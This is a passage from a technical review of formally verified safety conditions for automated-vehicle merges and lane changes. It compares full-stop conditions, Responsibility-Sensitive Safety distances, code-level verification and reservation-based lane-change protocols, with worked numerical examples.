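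2. **Sight does not retract.** The farthest point that the ego vehicle can see, on its own route and on the joining road, never moves closer. Suppose it sees 100 m of empty main road in the example above and sets off. A second later, a van blocks the view beyond 60 m. The software must now assume a vehicle at 60 m, but the condition requires 70 m.
3. **Speed limits do not rise near junctions.** The calculation uses the limit at the arriving vehicle's position. If that vehicle is 84 m away and the limit rises from 50 to 80 km/h after 20 m, it may legally accelerate. At 2.5 m/s², it is 20 m from the merging point after four seconds and needs 60 m to stop.
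4. **The cycle is short.** A vehicle at the speed limit must not cover more than its stopping distance in one cycle, since it could otherwise leave its free space before the software next acts. The slowest road sets the bound. If the lowest limit is 5 km/h and the braking rate is 3.4 m/s², the cycle may last at most 200 ms.

This list omits two assumptions. Bozga and Sifakis state the more important one just after the list, where they assume that every vehicle follows their policies. All vehicles then keep to the speed limit and leave enough room to stop fully behind the vehicle ahead. A driver at 30 m/s who follows another car at a distance of 54 m, or 1.8 seconds, leaves less than half of the required 132 m. Traffic with one such driver does not start in a safe state, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

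Part of the argument still holds in mixed traffic. The calculation for a single merge assumes only that the arriving vehicle drives no faster than V and can stop within B(V). It doesn't matter whether a person or a computer drives that vehicle, or how the other traffic behaves. The guarantee for the ego vehicle's own merge therefore depends on fewer assumptions than the theorem about all traffic.

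The list also leaves out the model's assumption that every vehicle responds within one cycle, which is much faster than a human driver can. By contrast, *Modeling Concurrency and Reconfiguration in Vehicular Systems* (2016) describes a safety proof for adaptive cruise control by Loos and colleagues that includes a worst-case response time along with bounds on braking and acceleration.

Bozga and Sifakis could also include a response time without changing their proof. They require only that B(0) = 0 and that B increases with speed. The stopping distance vρ + v²/(2b), where ρ is the response time, meets both requirements. With the 2.5-second response time that road designers in Texas assume, the arriving vehicle in the example needs 63 m to stop instead of 28 m, and the required distance rises from 84 m to 119 m.

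### Lane changes

The second part of the invariant uses a table of safety conditions, one for each kind of junction. The table covers yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops but has no row for lane changes, although Bozga and Sifakis classify a lane change as a merge. Their argument that no new vehicle can appear close ahead on an open road also leaves out lane changes, since it covers only vehicles from a joining or crossing road.

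The first assumption also excludes lane changes. Merges and crossings have fixed places on the map, but a lane change can start anywhere along a road with two lanes, so every metre of a motorway is a possible conflict point for many vehicles at once.

Cars that join traffic have long made it hard to prove traffic safe. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) warns that checking every possible arrangement of, say, four cars is not enough, because a fifth car can appear between the second and the third, and the new arrangement may be unsafe.

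Much of the theorem still applies. The lane-change rule requires the arriving vehicle to be at least B(V) behind the ego vehicle, and B(V) is also the distance at which the proof allows a new obstacle to appear. If the arriving vehicle treats the ego vehicle as the one ahead from the moment of the decision, its free space doesn't shrink. The rule also requires the ego vehicle to be able to stop behind the front vehicle, which is the first part of the invariant. The vehicle behind the ego vehicle in the old lane only gains room when the ego vehicle leaves.

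To complete the extension, the model would need several additions:

- During the move, the ego vehicle must count as present in both lanes. In the model, a vehicle is a point on a single route. The ego vehicle must also be able to stop behind the truck as well as the front vehicle until it has left the old lane.
- The arriving vehicle must respond to an indicator as if the ego vehicle were already in its lane. None of the policies contains this duty.
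- The required distance behind must include V·Δt for the cycle between the test and the start of the move. At 120 km/h this is 6.7 m, which raises the 163 m of the worked example to 170 m.
- Vehicles need a rule for choosing who goes first. On a three-lane road, one vehicle in the left lane and one in the right lane may test the same gap in the middle lane during the same cycle. Both tests pass, and both vehicles move in. The existing rule looks for lane changes only by the vehicles directly ahead and behind in the ego vehicle's own lane. A fixed priority, such as letting the vehicle from the right go first, would solve this.

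The second addition is the least realistic because it makes the ego vehicle's safety depend on the arriving driver noticing an indicator and reacting at once. A designer can avoid this dependence by treating the lane change as a merge whose merging point is the place where the ego vehicle finishes moving over. The calculation for the yield sign then works unchanged, and the arriving driver may ignore the ego vehicle until that point.

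This requires more room. In the worked example, with a three-second lane change over 75 m, the arriving vehicle must be 188 m behind, as in the condition of Li and colleagues. But that figure assumes the front vehicle is 167 m ahead. If it is only 92 m ahead, the calculation must allow for the ego vehicle braking throughout the move, because the simulation treats the front vehicle as stationary. The ego vehicle then needs 4.2 seconds to cover the 75 m, and the arriving vehicle must be 228 m behind.

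Others have proved lane changes safe in their own models. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes how Loos and colleagues started with two cars in one lane and worked up to any number of cars in any number of lanes, with lane changes allowed only when safe. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) reports that a tool took 0.12 seconds to derive a safety condition from a model of a lane change. The condition, which no one had supplied to the tool, is that the distance required for changing lanes must be at least the safe distance between cars.

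### Does the proof reach the software?

The theorem is about mathematical functions, but a vehicle runs code, which may contain errors or behave differently from the model. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, check the code itself. Using simple equations for the vehicle's motion and limits on what the car ahead may do, they compute a safe set, which contains the situations from which the vehicle can always stay within its limits if it acts correctly.

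A bounded model checker then examines the controller's code for any situation inside the safe set in which the code's output would take the vehicle outside it. If there is none, the vehicle stays in the set for as long as the equations hold. Checking a single step is enough, for the same reason as in Bozga and Sifakis's proof.

Nenchev and colleagues wrote seven well-known types of controller in C++ and checked them all:

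| Controller | Task | Lines of code | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | Cruise control | 10 | Failed | 3.0 min |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Cruise control | 15 | Failed | 5.1 min |
| Model-predictive | Cruise control | 5,521 | Passed | 6.1 min |
| Neural network | Cruise control | 1,672 | Failed | 21.4 min |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | 8 | Failed | 2.5 min |
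| Stanley | Lane keeping | 12 | Failed | 4.9 min |
| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | 1,521 | Passed | 7.8 min |

The two controllers that passed plan several steps ahead and have the vehicle's limits built in. The failing cruise controllers braked too gently when the car ahead slowed down and the gap was short. A controller can fail without crashing, because the limits include a minimum time gap of 0.8 seconds to the car ahead. A single setting can also cause a failure. The Stanley controller passed after Nenchev and colleagues doubled one of its parameters.

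The neural network had only 151 parameters, but the model checker couldn't finish within an hour. Nenchev and colleagues therefore checked the surrounding code with a tiny substitute network and used a specialised tool for the real network.

Passing this check gives only a limited guarantee of safety when merging. The equations assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s², while the ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s². Most cars can brake at about 7 m/s² in an emergency. The approach also assumes perfect perception, and Nenchev and colleagues leave lane changing to future work. A carmaker would have to repeat the check for each model, as *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025) does, because each vehicle has its own safe set.

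The method could probably be extended to a clearance condition. The invariant would replace the safe set, and the checker would have to try both values of the flag that records whether the condition has held. The loop that computes tt runs only 20 times for a four-second merge with a cycle of 0.2 seconds, well under the 1,000 repetitions that Nenchev and colleagues allow. The stopping distance would be harder to handle because it depends on the square of the speed, while their safe sets have flat boundaries. An engineer would have to approximate the curve and accept somewhat larger gaps.

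Software that is too complex to verify in full can be checked with a weaker method. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved that a vehicle reaches its target under a simplified model of the part of Autoware that steers it along a planned path. He then recorded the real code in simulation and tested whether it met the conditions of the proof. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 83.9 percent of the recorded stretches met them in a simple simulator and 77.3 percent in a more detailed one. The vehicle reached its target in all of those stretches, but the proof does not cover the rest. The speed tolerance matters for merging because an error of 0.8 m/s at 50 km/h changes the stopping distance by 3.4 m.

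Even less has been proved about autopilots that consist of a single AI model. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes formal verification of such systems under realistic disturbances as largely unexplored.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a verified process to translate a proof about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety into running Python code. The remaining task was to detect, while driving, when the proof applies. This is easy for a merge because, if the assumptions hold, V·tt + B(V) ≤ d stays true until the ego vehicle reaches the merging point. The software can therefore keep testing this condition, and a failure means that an assumption no longer holds.

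In the example with the 90 m gap, suppose the arriving driver is going at 60 km/h instead of 50. The condition fails after about 2.2 seconds. At that moment, the ego vehicle is moving at 5.5 m/s with 14 m left to the merging point, and it needs less than 5 m to stop.

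## Conditions that count the braking distance of the vehicle in front

A vehicle braking from 25 m/s at 8 m/s², about the most a car's tyres allow on a dry road, still travels 39 m before it stops. A relative-braking condition subtracts this distance from the required gap, while a full-stop condition does not.

The best-known condition of this form is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is based on the legal duty of care. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, so RSS requires only that it never causes a collision and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

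RSS lets the ego vehicle enter a gap even if the approaching driver will have to brake, as long as the gap leaves that driver room to brake at a moderate rate. It does not adopt the stricter rule that a vehicle may change lanes only if everyone else can carry on undisturbed, because a vehicle following that rule would block traffic.

### The safe distance, term by term

In the worst case that RSS allows for, a rear vehicle is following a front vehicle when the front driver brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected, at a rate b_max. The rear vehicle's initial speed is v_r and the front vehicle's is v_f. The rear driver takes a time ρ to respond and accelerates at a rate of up to a during that time. The rear driver then brakes at b_min, a moderate rate that every driver can be relied on to reach.

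The safe distance is the rear vehicle's travel minus the front vehicle's travel:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula gives the distance from the front bumper of the rear vehicle to the rear bumper of the front vehicle.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 s for response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear vehicle and 8 m/s² for the front one. The 0.3 s response time suits software, but the mean of 1.3 s that Savolainen and colleagues measured is more realistic for a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the values to differ between automated and human drivers and want regulators to set them.

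In the worked example, the arriving vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle, which will be in front of it, at 25 m/s:

| Term | Response time 0.3 s | Response time 1.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 9.0 m | 39.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.1 m | 1.7 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² from the speed then reached | 117.0 m | 132.8 m |
| Ego vehicle's braking distance at 8 m/s² | −39.1 m | −39.1 m |
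| Safe distance | 87 m | 134 m |

One extra second of response time adds 47 m. Of this, 30 m is the distance the arriving vehicle travels in that second at constant speed, and most of the rest comes from the extra 2 m/s it might gain before its driver brakes.

### Why comparing the stopping points is enough

The formula compares the positions where the two vehicles stop, so it doesn't directly check whether they touch before then. Hasuo's version of the proof shows why this is safe. If the front vehicle brakes harder than the rear one, then once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear vehicle stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear vehicle has stopped, and the formula covers both.

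This argument needs b_min to be smaller than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention the inequality only in passing, in their proof, while Hasuo lists it as a crucial assumption. An engineer could easily violate it by following Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' suggestion to use a higher b_min for automated vehicles, which brake more effectively than typical drivers.

Suppose the arriving vehicle is automated, drives at 33.3 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the ego vehicle brakes from 25 m/s at only 3.4 m/s². The arriving vehicle stops in 69 m and the ego vehicle in 92 m, so a condition that compares only their stopping points requires no initial gap. However, the arriving vehicle closes in by 7.5 m before it slows to the ego vehicle's speed. If it started 5 m behind, the two would collide, even though their calculated stopping points are 27 m apart.

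Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, give the distance for this case, ignoring response times. With braking rates b_r for the rear vehicle and b_f for the front one, it is

(v_r − v_f)²/(2·(b_r − b_f))

This case applies when the rear vehicle is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner than the front vehicle. Rizaldi and colleagues point out that the earlier traffic engineering models they reviewed assumed equal braking, so nearly all of them lacked this case.

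### The proper response

A safe distance prevents collisions only if drivers react when it is lost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the distance is too short, and prescribe a "proper response" from that moment. During the response time, the rear driver must not accelerate harder than a. After that, the driver must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The deadline to start braking needs more thought when a vehicle has just cut in. A vehicle that has stopped too close to the one in front must not set off. The front driver's only duty is not to brake harder than b_max.

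The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over the dangerous periods. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. At that moment, it equals the safe distance, which is just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The period therefore ends with the safe distance restored or the rear vehicle stopped, and the same argument applies to the next one.

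RSS requires every driver to keep checking its condition, whereas the ego vehicle checks the clearance condition of Bozga and Sifakis only once, before it moves. The proof does not hold if the front vehicle decelerates faster than b_max, for example because it hits something. Hasuo compares such events to a comet strike, for which nobody would hold the rear driver responsible.

### Sideways distance and cut-ins

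Two cars side by side on a motorway are far too close by the formula above, yet nobody is in danger while both stay in their lanes. RSS therefore adds a safe sideways distance, built on the same pattern. Each car may accelerate sideways towards the other during the response time, at a rate of up to a_lat, and then brakes its sideways movement at b_lat. A car that is moving towards the other at sideways speed u drifts by

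(u + u_ρ)·ρ/2 + u_ρ²/(2·b_lat), where u_ρ = u + a_lat·ρ

The safe sideways distance is the sum of both cars' drifts plus a small margin μ, because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

Suppose the ego vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s and the arriving vehicle keeps straight. With a response time of 0.3 s, a_lat of 0.5 m/s², b_lat of 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.1 m, the safe sideways distance is 1.1 m. Two 1.8 m wide cars in the middle of adjacent 3.5 m lanes are 1.7 m apart. The sideways distance becomes unsafe once the ego vehicle has moved 0.6 m, when its side is still about 0.3 m short of the lane marking.

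A situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. Whichever of them became unsafe last determines who has to act. Suppose the arriving vehicle is automated, so that the safe distance behind the ego vehicle is 87 m:

- **The arriving vehicle is 100 m behind when the ego vehicle starts to move over.** The sideways distance becomes unsafe while the distance along the lane is still safe, so the cut-in is permitted. The arriving vehicle gains 5 m per second, and after 2.6 seconds the distance along the lane becomes unsafe too. Its driver must then brake.
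- **The arriving vehicle is only 70 m behind.** The distance along the lane is unsafe from the start, and the situation becomes dangerous when the sideways distance does. The proper response is for both vehicles to stop moving sideways. The arriving vehicle isn't moving sideways, so the whole duty falls on the ego vehicle, which must brake its sideways movement. With the figures above, it comes to rest 0.5 to 0.7 m over the lane marking, still at least 0.1 m to the side of the arriving vehicle's path.

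This gives an exact meaning to the rule against cutting in recklessly, one of the five common-sense rules behind RSS. Another of those rules requires a driver to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing a different one. So if the ego vehicle cuts in at 70 m and keeps going, the arriving driver must still brake or steer away where possible, although the ego vehicle remains at fault.

Where two roads meet, the vehicles have no common lane along which to measure the distance between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead order them by their distance from the stretch that the two routes share. They count a pair of vehicles as safe if at least one of three conditions holds: the vehicle without priority can still stop before the shared stretch, as in the caution phase at a yield sign; the vehicle farther from the stretch can stop behind the nearer one, as in a merge; or the two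 can't be at the same point of the stretch at the same time. The third condition resembles the crossing condition of Li and colleagues.

### Both sides of the gap in the worked example

The proper response to one vehicle never conflicts with the proper response to another, because each only limits how the ego vehicle may accelerate or steer. The ego vehicle can therefore check the arriving vehicle and the front vehicle separately and obey the tighter limit.

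For the gap to the vehicle in front, the ego vehicle is the rear vehicle, and both vehicles drive at 25 m/s. With the example values, the safe distance is 7.5 + 0.1 + 81.9 − 39.1, or about 50 m.

| Condition | Behind | Ahead | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (Bozga and Sifakis) | 163 m | 92 m | 255 m |
| RSS, automated arriving vehicle (0.3 s) | 87 m | 50 m | 137 m |
| RSS, human arriving driver (1.3 s) | 134 m | 50 m | 184 m |

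The RSS distances are measured from bumper to bumper, so the ego vehicle's length must be added to them. In the random traffic assumed earlier, more than one gap in four is at least 137 m long and nearly one in five is at least 184 m, while only one in eleven is long enough for the full-stop condition.

Counting the front vehicle's braking distance doesn't always shorten the required gap, because RSS explicitly adds a response time that the full-stop condition leaves out. The RSS distance for the arriving vehicle reaches 163 m at a response time of about 1.9 s. At 2.2 s, the 90th percentile that Savolainen and colleagues report, it is 180 m, which is more than the full-stop condition requires.

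The two forms also fail differently when the vehicle in front stops dead. Under RSS, a rear driver who is exactly at the safe distance and brakes only at b_min then hits it at a speed of

v_f·√(b_min/b_max)

In the example, that is 25 × √0.5 = 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. If the rear driver brakes at 8 m/s² instead, there is no collision in any of the three RSS cases above, though on the front side the ego vehicle stops with only 2 m to spare. The example values leave a margin against a pile-up, but that margin depends on emergency braking and dry tarmac.

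### The response time hidden in a full-stop condition

The full-stop lane-change condition includes no response time, but the arriving driver usually has time to react because the ego vehicle doesn't normally stop instantly.

Suppose the arriving vehicle drives at the speed bound V and is exactly B(V) behind when the ego vehicle begins to brake from speed v. The ego vehicle covers a distance S before it stops. The arriving driver therefore has B(V) + S in which to stop, and uses V·ρ + B(V). The longest response time that still avoids a collision is

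ρ = S/V

In the worked example, V is 33.3 m/s and v is 25 m/s. The last column shows what remains if the ego vehicle brakes only at the end of a three-second lane change, by which time the gap has shrunk by 25 m:

| How the ego vehicle stops | Distance S | Time to react | Time to react after the lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 3.4 m/s² | 92 m | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 39 m | 1.2 s | 0.4 s |
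| Stopped dead by a crash | 0 m | none | none, and 25 m too little room |

The 2.8 s is longer than the 2.5 s that Texas road designers allow for. The 1.2 s is slightly less than the mean reaction time of 1.3 s, so if the ego vehicle made an emergency stop, about half of all drivers would react too late unless they then braked harder than 3.4 m/s², which most of them could do.

If the arriving vehicle drives at its measured 30 m/s instead of the speed limit, its driver's time reserve for a stop at 3.4 m/s² grows from 2.8 to 4.1 s, because stopping from 30 m/s takes 31 m less than stopping from the limit.

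Counting the ego vehicle's braking distance S gives the arriving driver time to respond, but this time falls quickly at low ego speeds because S grows with the square of the speed. If an ego vehicle joins an 80 km/h road at 10 m/s and then brakes at 3.4 m/s², it covers only 15 m before stopping, which gives the arriving driver 0.7 s. At 5 m/s, the driver gets less than 0.2 s. A full-stop condition therefore gives the arriving driver more time in a motorway lane change than at a yield sign, and an engineer who uses it at a yield sign should add a response time.

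The same arithmetic applies to the vehicle in front. With 92 m of room and a front vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle could take up to 1.6 s to react. An automated vehicle needs far less time, so much of that room is spare unless the front vehicle crashes.

The formulas of the two families are closely related. If b_max is infinite, the subtracted term in the RSS formula disappears and every vehicle ahead counts as standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this extreme would not allow a normal flow of traffic. If ρ is also zero and V replaces the measured speed, the formula reduces to B(V), the full-stop condition of Bozga and Sifakis. Setting ρ to the duration of the lane change, with no acceleration, gives the lane-change condition of Li and colleagues. At the other extreme, two vehicles with equal speeds and equal braking rates need only v·ρ between them, which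 drivers learn as the rule of keeping a time gap of a set number of seconds.

### What the formal proofs establish

Several groups have proved the safe distance with tools that check every step. Rizaldi and colleagues started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which demands a safe distance but doesn't say how long it must be. They modelled two braking vehicles in the proof assistant Isabelle and distinguished cases by where the rear vehicle comes to rest:

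- If it stops before the place where the front vehicle began to brake, the two never collide. This is the full-stop condition.
- If it would stop level with the front vehicle's final position or beyond it, a collision is certain.
- If it would stop between those two places, the vehicles collide only under the conditions described above, with the rear vehicle faster, braking harder and stopping sooner, and then only if the gap is too short.

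The resulting test reports a safe distance if and only if the modelled vehicles don't collide. Rizaldi and colleagues judged the problem, which has seven variables, too complex for another theorem prover's automatic procedure. They worked out the cases by hand and had Isabelle check them. Their result also filled a gap in earlier work by Loos and colleagues, who had proved that an adaptive cruise control keeps a certain distance but had assumed that this distance is safe.

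A program that Isabelle generated from the proof checked 3.9 million observations of vehicles on US Highway 101 and found the distance safe in 99.74 percent of them. That figure overstates how safe the distances were, because the model gives the rear driver a response time of zero. In the other 0.26 percent, the vehicles would have collided if both drivers had braked fully, even if the rear driver had reacted instantly. When the program allowed for larger measurement errors, the share it could certify as safe fell to 90.9 percent. The proof text that Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published under the same title adds a chapter on reaction times.

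*Slow Down, Move Over* verifies the RSS formula, including the response time, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Its central invariant is that the rear vehicle, braking at b_min, would stop behind the point where the front vehicle would stop if it braked at b_max. The proof shows that RSS driving preserves this invariant whatever the two drivers do within their limits. A further theorem shows that the RSS distance is minimal, meaning that if the vehicles start even slightly closer together, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. An engineer who wants a shorter gap must therefore change an assumption.

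In a simulated test of a deliberately faulty controller, the rear vehicle accelerated for one step too long. A monitor derived from the proof raised an alarm at that step, before the vehicles collided.

These theorems cover vehicles in a single lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* leaves the sideways case to future research because a car can reverse its sideways movement without stopping, which causes problems for the method. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues omit the proof of their sideways distance, calling it straightforward. The rule for cut-ins therefore has weaker support than the distance formula it relies on.

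Hasuo gives a general definition of an RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition must refer only to present speeds and positions, so that a computer can check it immediately. Carrying out the response from any state that meets the condition must avoid a collision. A vehicle is safe if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the vehicle is carrying out a response that it began while the corresponding condition held. Each rule must also make the vehicle behave responsibly, because the proofs for other vehicles assume that it does.

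This definition allows designers to use RSS with software that nobody can verify, such as a neural network planner. The complex planner drives the vehicle while a simple module watches the conditions. When the last condition that still holds is about to fail, the module hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. Only the module and the controller need a proof. The arrangement protects the vehicle only in situations for which someone has derived a rule, and Hasuo expects the list of such situations to be very long.

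Keeping a safe distance doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will reach its destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a car that has to cross two lanes to stop on the hard shoulder. If it only keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, it can remain trapped in its lane. For such cases, *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) sets out a logic whose statements include both a goal and a safety condition, so that a proof shows that the vehicle reaches the shoulder without hitting anything.

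### An extension for lane merges

The RSS distance applies from the moment the vehicles are in conflict, but a merging vehicle has to decide earlier. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Rule-Compliance Path Planner for Lane-Merge Scenarios Based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, account for the time in between. If the ego vehicle is to merge ahead of the arriving vehicle, they assume that the arriving driver accelerates as hard as possible during the first half of the merge, and they require the full RSS distance between the two vehicles at the halfway point.

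Suppose the merge in the worked example takes three seconds. In the first 1.5 seconds, the arriving vehicle covers up to 47 m and reaches 33 m/s, while the ego vehicle covers 37.5 m. The RSS distance for 33 m/s and a response time of 0.3 s is 112 m. The arriving vehicle must therefore be 122 m behind when the ego vehicle decides to merge, instead of 87 m. If no such gap appears, the ego vehicle must stop before its lane ends.

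When the gap is too short, the ego vehicle may send the arriving vehicle a radio request for help. The arriving vehicle then brakes gently to widen the gap, or accelerates so that the ego vehicle can merge behind it. If the arriving vehicle doesn't respond, the ego vehicle reverts to the stricter rule.

In simulation, Lin and colleagues compared their planner with an older one that steers by a map of virtual forces around the other vehicles. They report that their planner merged in 72.3 percent less time and took a path 53.4 percent shorter. The other vehicle slowed to below 10 m/s when the older planner merged, and to about 16 m/s when theirs merged without radio contact. They concede that this last merge came close to the other vehicle and might be too aggressive for heavy traffic.

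The evidence is thin, since it consists of one simulated encounter with one other vehicle and includes no proof about the rules. The printed distance formula also divides the front vehicle's speed, rather than the square of its speed, by twice the braking rate. In the worked example, this would give the front vehicle a braking distance of less than 2 m instead of 39 m. The error makes gaps longer than necessary, which wastes time but doesn't reduce safety.

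### Swerving

The proof that the RSS distance is minimal assumes that the rear driver can only brake. Hasuo reports that an extension by de Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki also allows the rear driver to swerve, which makes the safety condition much weaker.

The advantage appears at high speed because the time needed to move aside hardly depends on speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. Suppose both vehicles drive at the same speed, the front one brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear one can either brake at 4 m/s² or move 2 m aside, which takes two seconds at a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². Leaving out the response time, the required gaps are:

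| Speed of both vehicles | Gap needed to brake | Gap needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 14 m |
| 16 m/s (58 km/h) | 16 m | 16 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56 m | 16 m |

A driver can swerve only if the road beside the vehicle in front is free. In a lane change, the arriving driver may have the truck on one side and a barrier on the other. The ego vehicle can hardly check whether that driver has an escape route, let alone whether they would take it in time. Relying on a swerve makes more sense at the front of the gap, where the ego vehicle would do the swerving and can see whether the lane it has just left is still free.

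## Dividing the manoeuvre into stages that can be abandoned

In Bozga and Sifakis's lane-change program, the flag that ends the caution phase stays true once it is set, whatever happens behind the ego vehicle. While the ego vehicle is halfway across, the arriving driver might accelerate far past the speed limit, or a car from a third lane might pull in just behind the ego vehicle. The program has no instructions for either event because its assumptions rule out both.

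The vehicle itself can often still abandon the manoeuvre after starting it. In the merge described earlier, it starts 20 m before the merging point and takes four seconds to get there. For the first three seconds it can still stop before that point, but after that it can no longer do so. In a lane change, the vehicle can steer back as long as its place in the old lane stays free.

Several groups have therefore split the manoeuvre into more than two stages and let the vehicle abandon it during some of them. They disagree about how late the vehicle can do so because they expect different behaviour from the drivers behind.

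### Claiming a space before taking it

Hilscher, Linker and colleagues (2011), in *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, describe a motorway on which every car runs the same lane-change controller. Each car reserves a stretch of its lane that covers the car and the distance it needs to stop. Traffic is safe if no two reserved stretches overlap. A car changes lanes in these steps:

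1. It claims a stretch of the same length in the next lane, which corresponds to switching on the indicator.
2. If the claim overlaps a stretch that another car has reserved or claimed, it drops the claim and stays where it is.
3. Otherwise it may hold the claim for a limited time, and drops it if an overlap appears.
4. It turns the claim into a reservation. It now has space in both lanes and moves over within a fixed time.
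5. It gives up its reservation in the old lane.

The safety proof is short. Claims may overlap, so making one is harmless, and giving up a claim or a reservation can't create an overlap. Hilscher and colleagues assume that every car has a distance controller that keeps the reserved stretches apart while the cars drive. The only remaining step is turning a claim into a reservation, which a car may do only while its claim touches no other car's space. The proof considers at most two cars at a time, so it holds for any number of cars.

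The protocol also handles a case that Bozga and Sifakis leave open, in which cars from the left and right lanes head for the same place in the middle lane. The cars' claims overlap, so both stay in their own lanes. Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers*, show that a protocol without claims fails here, because each car would find the middle lane free and both would reserve the space at the same instant. They add that a car must hold its claim long enough for every nearby car to see it. After a clash, the cars should wait for random times before trying again, or they could clash forever. Even then, a car may never get its space in very heavy traffic.

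After the fourth step, however, the controller can only complete the change, even though the car hasn't yet moved sideways. The point of no return is therefore where Bozga and Sifakis put it, and the protocol adds a stage only before the decision.

Letting the car return to its old lane would have little downside. While the car moves over, it has space reserved in both lanes, and the model's rules let it give up either one. Doing so can't create an overlap, so the proof would still hold. The car behind in the old lane would have to stay back until the change was over, but it already does so in this protocol.

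The controller described so far needs to know how much road every other car has reserved, including its braking distance, which no sensor can measure directly. Hilscher and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which a car sees only the bodies of the others and sends out a request for help. A car behind it in the target lane agrees if its reserved stretch doesn't touch the claim and it is neither changing lanes nor helping another car. If no car answers in time and none has come into view in the target lane, the lane change may go ahead. Bochmann and colleagues simplify this exchange, so that the helper only reports its braking distance and the car that wants to change lanes decides.

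### From reserved space to measured distances

The proof of Hilscher and colleagues contains no lengths. They had built measurements into their logic at first and found, to their own surprise, that they never used them. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski (2015), in *Linking Spatial and Dynamic Models for Traffic Maneuvers*, supply the missing numbers for a car that has to get by without radio, among ordinary cars. Its controller may turn a claim into a reservation when three tests hold:

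- The distance to the front vehicle exceeds the car's own stopping distance.
- The distance to the arriving vehicle exceeds the longest stopping distance of any car.
- No car in the lane beyond the target lane is signalling towards it.

The two distance tests amount to the full-stop condition of Bozga and Sifakis, though they start from a different point. The indicator test differs because Bozga and Sifakis check the indicators of cars in the ego vehicle's own lane. Olderog and colleagues can ignore that lane because cars in it keep a full stopping distance apart, so their claims in the next lane can't overlap. Human drivers follow much more closely than that, so a vehicle in mixed traffic should watch the indicators on both sides.

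Olderog and colleagues also require more room in front, in both lanes. The distance there must exceed the braking distance plus the distance the car covers during the lane change. In the worked example that is 167 m, as in the condition of Li and colleagues, but it applies to the truck as well as to the front vehicle. A car that starts 167 m behind the truck can therefore turn back at any moment during the three-second lane change and still stop before the place where the truck was at the start.

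In Olderog and colleagues' version of the controller, the car turns its claim into a reservation as soon as the tests hold. This needs correcting before anyone builds the controller, because the indicator then gives other drivers no warning and the car doesn't hold its claim for as long as Bochmann and colleagues require.

### Checking a planned lane change against traffic rules

Both protocols assume that every driver cooperates. Pek, Zahn and Althoff's *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles* (2017) instead checks the ego vehicle's planned movement against the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The plan passes if, at every moment, the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in each lane it occupies. That distance comes from Rizaldi and colleagues' formula, extended to include a response time.

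Pek and colleagues assume that the vehicles ahead may brake as hard as they can at any time. They also assume that the approaching driver may accelerate as hard as the engine allows, up to somewhat above the speed limit, and may ignore the ego vehicle until it is entirely in the new lane. They choose this worst case because no regulation specifies when or how a driver must react to a merging vehicle.

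Under their engine model, a car at 30 m/s accelerates at about 1.3 m/s². In the worked example, the arriving vehicle would gain almost 4 m/s during a three-second lane change and come 20 m closer. With a response time of 1 s and a braking rate of 8 m/s² for both vehicles, it would then need a 65 m gap, so it must be about 86 m behind when the ego vehicle starts. This distance would be longer if the arriving driver braked less hard than the ego vehicle.

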